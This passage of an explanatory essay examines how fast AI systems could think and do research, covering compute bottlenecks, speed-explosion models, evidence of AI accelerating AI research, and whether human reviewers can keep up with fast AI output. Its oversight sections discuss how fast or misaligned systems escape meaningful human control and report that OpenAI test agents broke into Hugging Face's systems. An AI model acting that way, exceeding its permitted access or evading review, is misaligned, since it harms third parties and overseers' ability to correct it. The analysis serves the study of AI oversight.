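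Faster chips would let SlowCorp finish its training runs, but its working methods would still be wrong for its situation. The same critic pointed out that AI companies have developed their methods to suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position would struggle. One that had always been in that position would have automated far more of its experiments and learned to complete a training run in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the critic couldn't say by how much.

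This weakens the argument, because part of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from having too little time to adapt. AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable habits, but it would have 50 years of thinking time to change them. The gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp could therefore be smaller than the loss from NormalCorp to SlowCorp.

Another objection is that companies already balance their spending on people and chips, and that a large increase in either one would help less than a large cut would hurt. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either people or chips useless.

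A commenter replied that the relevant number is how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best models. That number has not grown in the same way, because the models have grown along with the supply of chips. Also, some ideas help small models but fail in large ones, and researchers could hardly have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on a model as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

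A fast company could respond by aiming for smaller models, so that it could run many full-scale experiments. One estimate is that it would have to train with about a thousandth of the computing, a loss equal to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. At 20 times the usual pace, it would make that up in under three months. But the plan fails if the most important discoveries can only be made with large models.

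Researchers at AI companies also expect a shortage of chips to matter. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times faster. Forethought concluded that even with 900 times as much thinking, computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Five people is a small sample, but they know from their own work how often they wait for chips.

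### Can thinking replace computing power?

Economists describe this dispute with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how easily one input can stand in for another, in this case thinking for computing power. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of experiments by designing them better. When it is below 1, more thinking helps less and less, and the supply of chips sets a ceiling on progress. If thinking increases k times while computing power stays the same, research effort grows by a factor of

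(s × k^r + 1 − s)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and s is the weight of thinking in research. When σ is 0.5, r is −1, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law with s in place of p. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes k^s, which has no ceiling.

In the table, s is 0.7 because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that labour accounts for around 70% of research spending across the economy.

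| σ | Research effort with 50 times as much thinking | With a million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 15 times | about 16,000 times |
| 2.58 | 30 times | about 560,000 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, that would suggest it can replace labour. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

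Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, counting experiments at the scale of the leading models instead of raw computing power. Such experiments became more expensive relative to salaries because the models grew so fast. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

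The two results differ because they rest on opposite answers to the question that divided Greenblatt and Lifland's commenters, which was whether small experiments are good enough. The data are too limited to settle that question. They cover only four companies and 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

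*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It cites a different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but they support opposite conclusions. The paper proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

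The weight of thinking, s, is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If s is one third and σ is 1, 50 times as much thinking would multiply research effort by only 3.7, compared with 15 in the table.

For software, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage. The estimate concerns people, not chips, so it doesn't settle the argument about AI research. But it suggests that speed will reach a low limit wherever people keep doing part of the work at their old pace.

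### The most exposed fields

A fast mind gains the most where it can test its ideas on a computer and a program can quickly tell whether they worked. Mathematics is the clearest case, because software can check a formal proof and nothing physical has to happen between steps. Writing faster code and designing algorithms with a clear test of success are similar. Liang adds predicting protein shapes and improving chip layouts, where AI already does very well.

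Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate in such easily checked work without a matching acceleration in the wider economy. AI could probably speed up some attacks on computer systems too, since the attacker often finds out at once whether an attempt worked. Liang counts carrying out known attacks as routine work for an AI.

A faster mind would speed up AI research less than mathematics, because large experiments need scarce chips, but some tests need few. Researchers can quickly measure whether a change makes an existing model run faster, while testing a new model design may take a long training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect this difference to produce spurts of progress. If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the company can save at most half of its computing power, so progress slows again unless AI starts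 to improve the other process too.

A faster mind would speed up drug development, much of laboratory biology and the design of public policy the least, because the evidence comes from bodies and institutions that change slowly. It could still help a lot by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail, but each trial would take about as long as it does now.

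## Why might the gap widen as AI systems improve?

Human thinking is about as fast as it was fifty years ago, while almost everything that determines an AI's speed can improve. Engineers can build faster hardware, researchers can find better algorithms or train smaller models that work equally well, and companies can run more copies. If only one side can get faster, the gap should grow. But some of these improvements, such as running more copies, only add more chains of thought and don't speed up any single one.

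| Improvement | Serial speed of one copy | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Faster memory, or faster links between chips | Rises | Rises |
| More chips for each copy | Rises, by less each time | Falls for each chip |
| More chips in total, running more copies | No change | Rises |
| Smaller model of equal ability | Rises | Rises |
| Fewer reasoning tokens for the same answer | No change per token, but the answer comes sooner | More answers |

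An improvement that raises serial speed may raise it by less than the headline figure suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year. Developers often increase a model's weights and its training text in the same proportion, so the computing needed for training grows with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, a threefold reduction in computing lets them cut the number of weights by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Fetching the weights takes most of the time per token, so the smaller model could write up to 1.7 times faster on the same chips.

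### The end of rising clock speeds

Until the mid-2000s, the simplest way to raise serial speed was to wait for processors with faster clocks. Intel's best desktop processors ran at 200 megahertz in 1996 and at 3.8 gigahertz by the end of 2004, so clock rates doubled about every two years.

Engineers could speed up chips without making them hotter because smaller transistors used less power. A transistor's power use depends on its size, its clock rate and the square of its voltage. When engineers made transistors 30% smaller in each direction, twice as many fitted into the same area. If they also lowered the voltage by 30%, each transistor used half as much power, even with a 40% faster clock, so the chip's total power use stayed the same.

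By about 2005 the voltage was close to one volt, and engineers couldn't lower it much further. Transistors designed for lower voltages don't switch off completely, so they constantly leak current and waste power. With the voltage fixed, the same step to smaller transistors and a faster clock doubles a chip's heat. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip instead of making each processor much faster.

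If clock rates had kept doubling every two years, they would have reached nearly 8,000 gigahertz by 2026. The fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz. The A100 in Erdil's calculation runs at 1.41 gigahertz, which is slower than a good home computer in 2004.

Older forecasts often treated "computing speed" as one quantity, but total computing capacity kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising. The end of rising clock speeds therefore doesn't undermine predictions of when a computer would match the brain's total capacity, but forecasters can no longer assume that cheaper computing will make each machine think faster.

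### Machines that design faster machines

The most dramatic argument for a widening gap dates from 1985, when processor clock speeds were still rising. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, considered what would happen if machines did the research that makes computers faster. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) calls the argument Solomonoff's law and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

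Yudkowsky's version starts with computing speed doubling every two years, because that is how long researchers need to achieve it. Now let AI systems of equal ability do the research. They take two years over the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year, and the next two take six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

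after which speed would, on paper, be infinite. Writers call this loop a speed explosion.

The philosopher David Chalmers examined the idea in 2010, along with the related idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines instead of faster ones. He also listed what might prevent either, including diminishing returns, disasters and a decision by people not to go ahead. Hutter agrees with most of his analysis and adds that the laws of physics probably rule out a literal infinity. But he thinks today's computers are so far from those limits that the process could still change the world completely before it stopped.

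The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so suppose each doubling needs g times as much thinking as the last. The designers' speed doubles each time, so each round takes g/2 times as long as the one before. The total is

2 × (1 + g/2 + (g/2)² + …) = 4 / (2 − g) years,

provided that g is less than 2. If g is exactly 2, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, just as it did when people did the work. If g is more than 2, progress slows down.

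Some delays don't shrink when the designers think faster. A new chip design may need a new factory, and a new AI model needs a training run. If each doubling includes a fixed six-month delay, n doublings take at least n/2 years, so the total time grows without limit as n increases.

| Doubling | g = 1 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 1, with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
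| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.75 |
| First ten together | 4.0 | 7.5 | 20 | 9.0 |
| All doublings | 4 | 8 | No limit | No limit |

A delay keeps the machines' speed from becoming infinite, but the gap still widens. In the last column, ten doublings make the machines about a thousand times faster in nine years, and after that their speed doubles roughly every six months. Hutter expects machines to build the factories too, at an ever faster pace. That would shorten the delay, though pouring concrete and etching silicon would still take some time.

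The end of rising clock speeds also weakens the loop, because a doubling of computing power now mostly lets twice as many copies run rather than making each copy think twice as fast. If the parallelisation penalty is as harsh as an exponent of 0.4, twice as many copies do research only 1.32 times faster. With g = 1, successive doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.15 years, and so on, for a total of a little over eight years instead of four. The total is finite only if g is below 1.32, rather than below 2.

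### How a speed explosion would look from inside

Hutter considers who would notice a speed explosion by imagining a society of minds in a simulated world. If engineers double the speed of the whole simulation, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to move at half its former speed. If the simulation's speed followed Yudkowsky's series to its end, the inhabitants could live through an endless future in four calendar years, while the outside world seemed to slow almost to a halt.

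People outside would see the inhabitants speed up. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. An hour recorded at 50 times human speed would take 50 hours to watch at a human pace. Hutter also expects the inhabitants to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. He doubts that linking brains to computers would help for long, because only the artificial part of the combined mind could keep getting faster.

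If the engineers used the extra computing power to add inhabitants, no individual would think faster, but the society might still produce more inventions per year.

Unlike Hutter's simulated society, an AI doing research has experiments and human colleagues that don't speed up with it. Hutter also considers this case. Speeding up only the mind has the same effect as slowing down everything around it, so the mind has more time to think about each observation. He expects this to improve its decisions, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with the same information.

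Hutter also warns against treating speed as intelligence. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so thinking a million times faster will not make a perfect player any better. If people were already close to an upper limit on intelligence, they could understand a fast society by watching it in slow motion. Hutter thinks people are unlikely to be that close, so a slow replay might not help.

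### More research effort without faster minds

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that progress could accelerate greatly even if no single mind got faster. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. If human effort grows by 4% a year, AI labour grows by more than 2,000%, or more than 21-fold, each year.

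Three trends are improving AI systems. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power for their largest training runs each year. Better training methods have the same effect as tripling computing power, and improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, have roughly the same effect again. Together, the three trends are equivalent to increasing computing power more than 30-fold.

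While AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, this growth makes little difference to the total. Suppose AI labour catches up, so that people and AI systems each contribute one unit of effort. A year later people contribute about 1.04 units and AI systems 21, so the total is 11 times as large. According to the paper, growth of this kind should produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

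With a parallelisation exponent of 0.4, though, an 11-fold increase in effort would make progress only about 2.6 times faster in the first year. The projection also assumes that companies can keep buying chips at the present rate and that AI systems will be able to do every kind of work that research needs. Even so, human research labour grows so slowly that AI labour could quickly overtake it while falling well short of the projection.

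### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has built an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

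The index describes who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give only a 1.35-fold speedup. Anthropic compiles the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-produced work is risky.

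Anthropic has also set a threshold for when AI makes its research progress twice as fast as before. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The company seems to have been less certain in the confidential version. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible, according to Brinsa.

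METR's later finding of a twofold speedup at Anthropic is based largely on test scores. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It also concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

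If about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, as METR estimates, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The estimates have risen quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists three published within about six weeks. Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR then gave 1.9. METR's figure is higher than the one before it because METR included new models that Anthropic has not released, so the rising estimates don't mean that research sped up each time.

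The result depends heavily on those models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and thezvi writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Infobae adds METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

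The choice of starting period also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. But Anthropic's rule compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic once improved its models faster than in that period, the factor under its rule would be smaller. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

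Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much.

### Does each improvement speed up the next?

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence for a twofold speedup can't establish whether it will compound. A speed explosion requires each gain to produce another, but better coding tools could double the pace of research once without causing any further speedup.

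AI progress has sped up before for a reason that doesn't depend on AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. People did most of the work of inventing these models.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares how strongly better AI speeds up research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of models to the next. The paper adds that progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and that the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

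Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of this kind in September 2026, asking whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the company added no people or chips. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore taken about twice as much effort as the one before, giving a g of about 2.

In their model, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The next doubling needs twice the effort, so progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make research at least twice as productive. That requires a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

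Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. When Anthropic introduced its coding agent in February 2025, it offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points make research about 1.5 times as productive. With the same people and chips, the next doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

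Two of the researchers who made the estimate call it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker than they calculate. But the gain per point is an average over more than a year and seems to be rising, so the loop may be stronger now.

In an October poll, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated a twelvefold gain, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This doubling would put the loop above the threshold if the internal model scores less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But such polls are weak evidence, and in a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions.

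The loop can also stall after a strong start. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements help large models far more than small ones. A company could accumulate many such improvements and still have to wait for enough chips to use them.

Better AI models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still better models. This loop can sustain progress even when better algorithms alone wouldn't, but it is slower than improving algorithms because each round has to wait for customers to pay and factories to deliver chips.

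Outsiders have little chance of settling this question for now. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder problems

AI companies use most of their efficiency gains to make models better, and better models are often slower. The leading models of autumn 2026 write at less than twice the speed Erdil calculated in 2024, so serial speed has not doubled every few months. Longer reasoning delays their answers further.

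Growth in model size offsets some of the speed gains from better hardware. If training compute grows 4.5-fold each year and developers increase weights and training text in equal proportion, the number of weights grows by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1, each year. Memory would have to get 2.1 times faster each year to keep the writing speed constant. Models that use only some of their weights for each token avoid part of this slowdown.

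Running the models also takes a growing share of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips has good reason to run many slower copies, which cost less per token than a few fast ones.

The problems also get harder. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. The Decoder reports that they made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of about 4% per step. METR estimates that each 1% took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already heavily optimised, the models made only small contributions.

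*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. If the robot can't reach any higher, making it faster only empties the lower branches sooner. A more capable robot could reach new branches, so AI's contribution depends on whether its capabilities grow faster than the easy work runs out.

These trends mostly slow down the newest, most capable models. Once a model can do a kind of work, developers can look for a smaller one that does it equally well. The first system to match a good research team may therefore be expensive and not much faster than the team. But if smaller models of equal ability ran 1.7 times faster each year, they would be three times as fast as the first system after two years and about 15 times as fast after five, even with no improvement in hardware.

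## Can people check work that is produced much faster than they can read it?

People can check everything a fast AI produces only if checking the work takes a tiny fraction of the time they would need to do it. This is true of some work, such as mathematical proofs written so that a computer can verify them. With most software and research, checking takes long enough that a company running many fast copies of an AI has to choose which parts of the copies' work people will check.

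### A slow executive and a slow-motion film

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of the company they run. In the version retold in Clark's newsletter Import AI, the staff are ordinary humans, no cleverer than their boss. A one-hour meeting with the executive lasts 50 hours for the staff, more than a working week. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through nearly 17 days. A report that takes the executive three hours to read is six days out of date by the last page.

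Aguirre considers human control meaningful only if people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow executive would struggle with most of these, since an executive can't override a decision before hearing about it. Aguirre says the executive loses control partly because the company is fast, but also because one person can take in only so much information and because the staff's goals come to differ from the executive's.

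Much depends on whether the staff share the executive's goals. Staff who did would write short summaries, save the important decisions for the executive and wait for an answer. The executive would miss almost everything that happened and still get roughly the company they had hoped for. The heads of large companies already direct far more work than they could read in a lifetime, with help from accountants, auditors and middle managers who work at the same pace as everyone else. The slow executive needs such people even more, but has much less time to find out whether one of them is lying.

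A second analogy comes from a researcher who has spent about 12 years trying to persuade people that AI is dangerous. He shows them a slow-motion film of a train stopping at a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He then asks viewers to imagine AI systems acting 10 million times faster than humans for a year. He suggests that people would seem like plants or rocks to such systems, and might be useful mainly for their atoms.

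One viewer calculated that the film is slowed only 26 times, since it was shot at 1,300 frames per second and apparently played at 50. People already look like statues when slowed that much, and a 26-fold speed advantage is well within the range that forecasters expect of AI. At 10 million times human speed, one second would be equivalent to 116 days, but the only support for the 10 million figure is the comparison of transistors with neurons.

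Other viewers objected that thinking faster doesn't let a machine move faster. Flying a drone at 100 times its normal speed would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because the energy of motion rises with the square of speed. The film also encourages people to picture an AI as a sped-up human mind, though the ways its thinking differs from a human's may matter more.

The weakest step is from "people look like plants" to "AI will treat them as raw material". Plenty of people look after trees that grow too slowly for anyone to see. A sped-up copy of a friend would still be a friend. Speed alone doesn't make a mind alien or hostile, and an argument that AI will be either has to start from the AI's goals. The film does show how little people could do about a fast and hostile mind, which could finish what it was doing before anyone on the platform had turned round.

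### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose N copies of a model each work at k times human speed. In an hour they do N × k hours of human work. If checking takes a share v of the time that the work would have taken a person, then checking all of it requires

N × k × v people.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI at 10 times human speed, and checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it (v = 0.1). Checking all the work then takes 1,000 × 10 × 0.1 = 1,000 reviewers, so a company with 100 reviewers can check a tenth of it. These figures assume that the copies run only during the reviewers' working hours. If the copies run day and night while each reviewer works 40 of the week's 168 hours, checking all the work takes 4,200 reviewers.

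| Checking time as a share of working time (v) | People needed for 1,000 copies at 10 times human speed | Share that 100 people can check | Most that a fixed team can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 100 | All | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 10 | All | 1,000 times |

The last column follows from the same formula. A team that used to do the work and now spends all its time checking can raise its output by a factor of at most 1/v, however fast the copies are. The project that ten copies finish in ten minutes takes ten people four weeks, or 1,600 hours of work. At a v of 0.1, checking it would take 160 hours, or two working days for the ten people. The project would still take about a tenth as long as before, but almost all of that time would be spent on review.

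The company in *AI 2027* runs 300,000 copies of its AI at 50 times human speed. By the formula, it would need 1.5 million reviewers if v is 0.1, and still 15,000 if v is 0.001.

The formula leaves out some problems, such as faults in how the parts of a project fit together, which reviewers may miss when each checks only one part. The value of v also varies. It falls when good tests exist, and it rises when the faults are subtle, when someone has hidden them on purpose, or when the reviewer no longer knows the subject well. Nobody has measured v for AI research as a whole, but companies have begun to record what their reviewers do when output rises.

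### What reviewers do when output doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

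The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of the April pull requests as written by AI. Total volume rose 3.1-fold because the number of active developers also grew. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

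| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers don't seem to have become lazier, but their visible checking didn't keep up with the extra work. By these figures, the number of pull requests that got a written comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading, which the records don't capture.

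He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly. They call the share of pull requests that developers merged "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. After merging a change written by AI, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These measures would miss a lot. Developers undo a change only after someone notices the fault, and the share of changes they undo can fall simply because the total has grown. Merge rates are a poor measure of quality once reviewers approve more without comment. Bug fixes also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests at the same level of AI use, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI code. The results make it unlikely that cutting human review did quick and obvious damage at this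 company, but they can't rule out slower damage.

An AI developer may also have less chance to find its mistakes later. Customers complain when business software breaks, but a fault in the code that trains a model can end up in the model itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that such a fault may be impossible to detect and can require retraining to remove.

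Studies of open-source projects differ on how much attention AI's work receives. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares five coding agents with human developers. Developers merged the agents' pull requests faster on average, but commented more on those from four of the five agents. The paper suggests that the agents' changes may be smaller and easier to assess. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Quick merging can therefore mean that the work was easy to check or that nobody checked it. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes of similar size to get from the first human review to merging.

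Researchers at AI companies still often have to correct their agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Without these interventions, OpenAI's reported success rates for long tasks would presumably have been lower. The figure is approximate because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes.

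However, researchers can intervene without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that people can steer an agent just by looking at its results and telling it to try again. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world".

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. If an agent produced only as much work per hour as a person, and checking that work took a tenth as long as a person would need to do it (v = 0.1), full review would take nearly a third of every researcher's day. If agents produced ten times as much per hour, each researcher would need about three people just to check their agents' work.

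### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept what a machine produces without checking it carefully enough, a tendency called automation bias. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review the research on people working with AI and call automatic acceptance the main way such teams fail. They also find that simply combining a person with an AI often gives worse results than using the better of the two alone. Much of the evidence comes from experiments done with simple classifiers before today's language models existed, and the results vary widely between experiments.

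A more recent survey, cited by Margondai and colleagues, covered 936 uses of generative AI by 319 office workers. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critically they thought about its output. The data were self-reported, and checking a reliable tool less often can be sensible. But reliability also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. If one piece of work in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer reads 99 good ones for every bad one and has good reason to expect the next to be good.

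Making people accountable for their decisions seems to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation. But accountability doesn't give reviewers more time. If a reviewer has twice as many changes to approve and will be blamed for any mistake, they can do the job properly only by approving fewer of them.

Reviewers may also get worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, and they were not significantly faster on average. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that automation leaves airline pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakens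 their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which is similar to what reviewers of AI work must do.

The best-known medical evidence is more doubtful. After doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the result. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI erodes skill in general, partly because older tools such as calculators mostly didn't. If AI does erode skill, v will rise as companies hand over more work to it, and they will need more reviewers while fewer people are able to do the job.

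People have to notice that something needs checking before they can check it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to look through them.

The breach of Hugging Face's systems took place over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the July 11 weekend hack* puts the full delay at ten days. An agent running continuously at ten times human speed could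 do 100 days of human thinking in that time. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents to look at, so the delay doesn't measure how fast people read.

### Checking a sample

A company that can't check everything can check pieces chosen at random. If a share f of the work is faulty and reviewers check n pieces, the chance that they find at least one fault is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits. If a quarter of the work is faulty, 17 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one fault. The table gives their figures for fault rates of 5% and above, and figures calculated with the same formula for lower rates.

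| Share of work that is faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a fault | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the total amount of work. Ninety checks are as informative about a million pieces of work as about a thousand, so the number of reviewers needn't grow with the number or speed of the copies. This makes sampling the least laborious way to find out whether a system's work is generally sound.

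Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare fault. If one change among 10,000 would let an intruder into the company's computers, 90 random checks have less than a 1% chance of including it. Sampling also works only if reviewers recognise a fault when they see it and the system can't predict which pieces they will check. When a sample turns up a fault, someone still has to find any others.

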